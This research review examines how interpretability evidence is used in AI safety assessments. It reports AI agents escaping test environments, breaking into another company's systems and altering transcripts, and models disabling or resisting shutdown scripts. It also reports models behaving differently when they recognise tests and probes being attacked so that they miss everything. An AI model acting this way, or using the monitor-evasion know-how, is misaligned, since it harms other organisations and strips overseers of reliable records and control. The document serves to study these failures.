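System cards, which developers publish to describe a model's capabilities and safety tests, now cite work on model internals, but little of that work consists of circuit explanations.

The best-known example is the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Henry describes it, the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 test scenarios, but its output expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80% of them. Researchers then looked for steering vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that can strengthen or weaken a concept. They derived some from simple pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one. When they used the vectors to weaken the concept of being tested, the rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8% or 9% with some directions, though most settings gave between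 0% and 5%. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

This result shows that zero bad actions in testing was poor evidence of zero bad actions elsewhere. It doesn't show how the model recognised a test or how that recognition changed its choices. Anthropic thought the recognition mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%. The rise may also have occurred because the steering vector contains some concept related to misalignment and produces bad actions the model would never otherwise take. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises this possibility but doubts that it is what happened.

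The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs, a circuit method, among the interpretability methods Anthropic experimented with during the alignment assessment. The others were features from sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The card calls all three "practical tools". An attribution graph for one prompt can help explain an unexpected answer, but it can't support a claim that the model is safe on prompts no one has graphed.

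Anthropic went further in using internal evidence to assess the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 received such a score on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

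These scores concern whether awareness of a test contributed to individual choices, but they don't give the size or direction of its effect, which is cheema's main criticism of the system card. Awareness might improve a model's behaviour, or it might lead the model to treat the situation as a game and behave worse. To measure the effect, researchers would need to suppress the awareness and compare the model's behaviour with and without it, as they did with Sonnet 4.5. The scores also depend on a judge's opinion that a readout and an action are connected, which is weaker evidence than an intervention showing that one caused the other.

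A readout shows which concepts a model represents but doesn't trace how later components use them. Anthropic's J-lens, one such readout tool, estimates what an intermediate activation expresses by using derivatives averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate map to each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readouts. The new version more reliably finds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, but it still produces a single linear map for each layer, with no graph of the components between the concept and the answer.

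Investigations of real incidents have a mixed record. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

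Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". OpenAI's 51-page report didn't contain them either. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. So at least in the published investigations, the evidence came from what the agents did and wrote. OpenAI also said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have issued an alert more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time.

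Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant work into such investigations, according to Lindsey. Anthropic's *Alignment* research page lists an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents and an October 2026 report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the context influenced its decision. Partial explanations suit these questions because the output already exists and researchers can test possible causes against it.

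| Evidence | Method | Includes a circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card | Steering against awareness of tests | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card | Attribution graphs, features and activation oracles | Yes, in the attribution graphs |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 audit scores | Internal readouts with a judge | No circuit in the published scoring method |
| METR and OpenAI reports on Hugging Face | Transcripts and written reasoning | No |

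Behaviour can also outweigh internal evidence in the overall judgement of safety. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Whether to keep pursuing full understanding

Limits like these have led two of the largest interpretability teams to change their priorities. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed by progress, including their own. They cited dictionaries' reconstruction error, self-repair, and the difficulty of explaining models that reason at length and use tools. They now choose a safety problem, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods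 first.

One of their examples involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need a circuit to test their explanation. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so an explanation that works for one model may not hold for another.

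Their experience with sparse autoencoders also favoured simple methods. They had expected classifiers built from interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, features did not outperform a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things no one thought to look for, such as features that distinguish people a model knows about from people it doesn't.

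Critics think this approach gives up too much. One commenter in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that no one could have predicted the benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work, so choosing research by its expected payoff can exclude the most important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can greatly reduce risk even if they never solve the whole problem. Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. The disagreement is largely about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, since a long search for basic understanding is less attractive if they may be only a few years away.

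*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a more specific objection, that measuring success by practical tasks discourages work on understanding. Researchers then have to compete with methods that avoid the extra effort of looking inside the model, and their work continues if it beats those methods, whether or not it explains anything. The paper also argues that tools that describe activations in words can report thoughts the model never had. The Google DeepMind team replies that tasks can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to predict what change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. This is a good answer for explanations of known behaviours, but it is less convincing for mechanisms that no one suspects, because there is no prediction to test.

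Anthropic changed direction partly because of doubts about relying on what models write. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, methods that worked on Gemini's shutdown behaviour will miss more of what matters. Lindsey's team is therefore developing monitors that read activations directly, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

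A model might also learn to evade these monitors. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which attacks caused a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to go from detecting its target to missing every case. The attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which a deployed model would not normally have. But a developer that trains a model against a monitor's warnings could accidentally reward the model for hiding the signal instead of changing the behaviour.

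Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, cites a similar concern in defending full reverse engineering. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares current methods to finding a software bug by printing messages throughout a program, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on very different future models if researchers know why it works. Steering that succeeds for unknown reasons might stop working without warning.

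Gao writes that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests the field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. He sees this as a clear way to measure progress. He thinks a plausible goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Such a model might reveal patterns that make larger models easier to study.

A commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a capable model contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind. Even with unlimited time for each question, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates an answer about one behaviour to be certain of it. Self-repair and heads that suppress the right answer make even approximate arguments difficult. The same obstacle prevents truncated circuits from showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

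Another commenter defended the ambitious approach without claiming certainty. The commenter argued that any warning signal loses value as developers optimise against it, but a deeper explanation might let them correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing the warning. AI could also do much of the work, so a project that seems to need ten years of human effort might take less time. This is a reasonable case for continuing the research, but it doesn't justify relying on full understanding in decisions about models that companies are releasing now.

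Goodfire's recent work is the most optimistic evidence for the ambitious side. Cammarata's essay claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But as Henry notes, the figures come from preliminary audits, and the only graph from a model of that size is "a hand-picked slice". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Even if most neurons can be understood, showing that a model contains nothing dangerous would also require understanding the remaining neurons and how neurons work together.

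### Using partial explanations with other safeguards

Nanda thinks interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. Henry quotes him as saying that it is "not the one thing that will save us", although Nanda thinks its value for systems that come before superintelligence would justify the investment. A monitor that misses many problems can still help if it catches some that other methods miss.

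Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous actions, and a monitor of activations also misses 20%. If their failures are independent, 4% of dangerous actions will get past both. If half the actions that one misses also get past the other, the figure is 10%. If they miss exactly the same actions, it stays at 20%. The benefit of the second monitor therefore depends on how much their failures overlap, which may be a lot if developers design both monitors around the same known examples of deception.

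There are reasons to expect monitors of internals and monitors of transcripts to fail somewhat independently. Agents can edit a transcript, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, without changing the activations that a monitor has already recorded. A model may also represent a concept that it never mentions. But monitors of internals have their own weaknesses, such as unusual text, where dictionaries do worst.

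Henry acknowledges that a clean result could give false reassurance. Researchers can limit this danger by measuring how often a method finds a problem that they have planted, but most circuit studies lack such a detection rate. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues that Google DeepMind discusses, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it without being told what it was. If a method found the goal in 18 of 20 such models, a negative result on a similar model would be some evidence that it had no hidden goal.

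Planted problems are hard to make realistic. In the hidden-goal experiment, the researchers had access to a dataset with a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, so some successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search. A goal that arose by accident over months of training might leave no such documents, so a method's success on planted goals could greatly overstate its chance of finding an accidental one.
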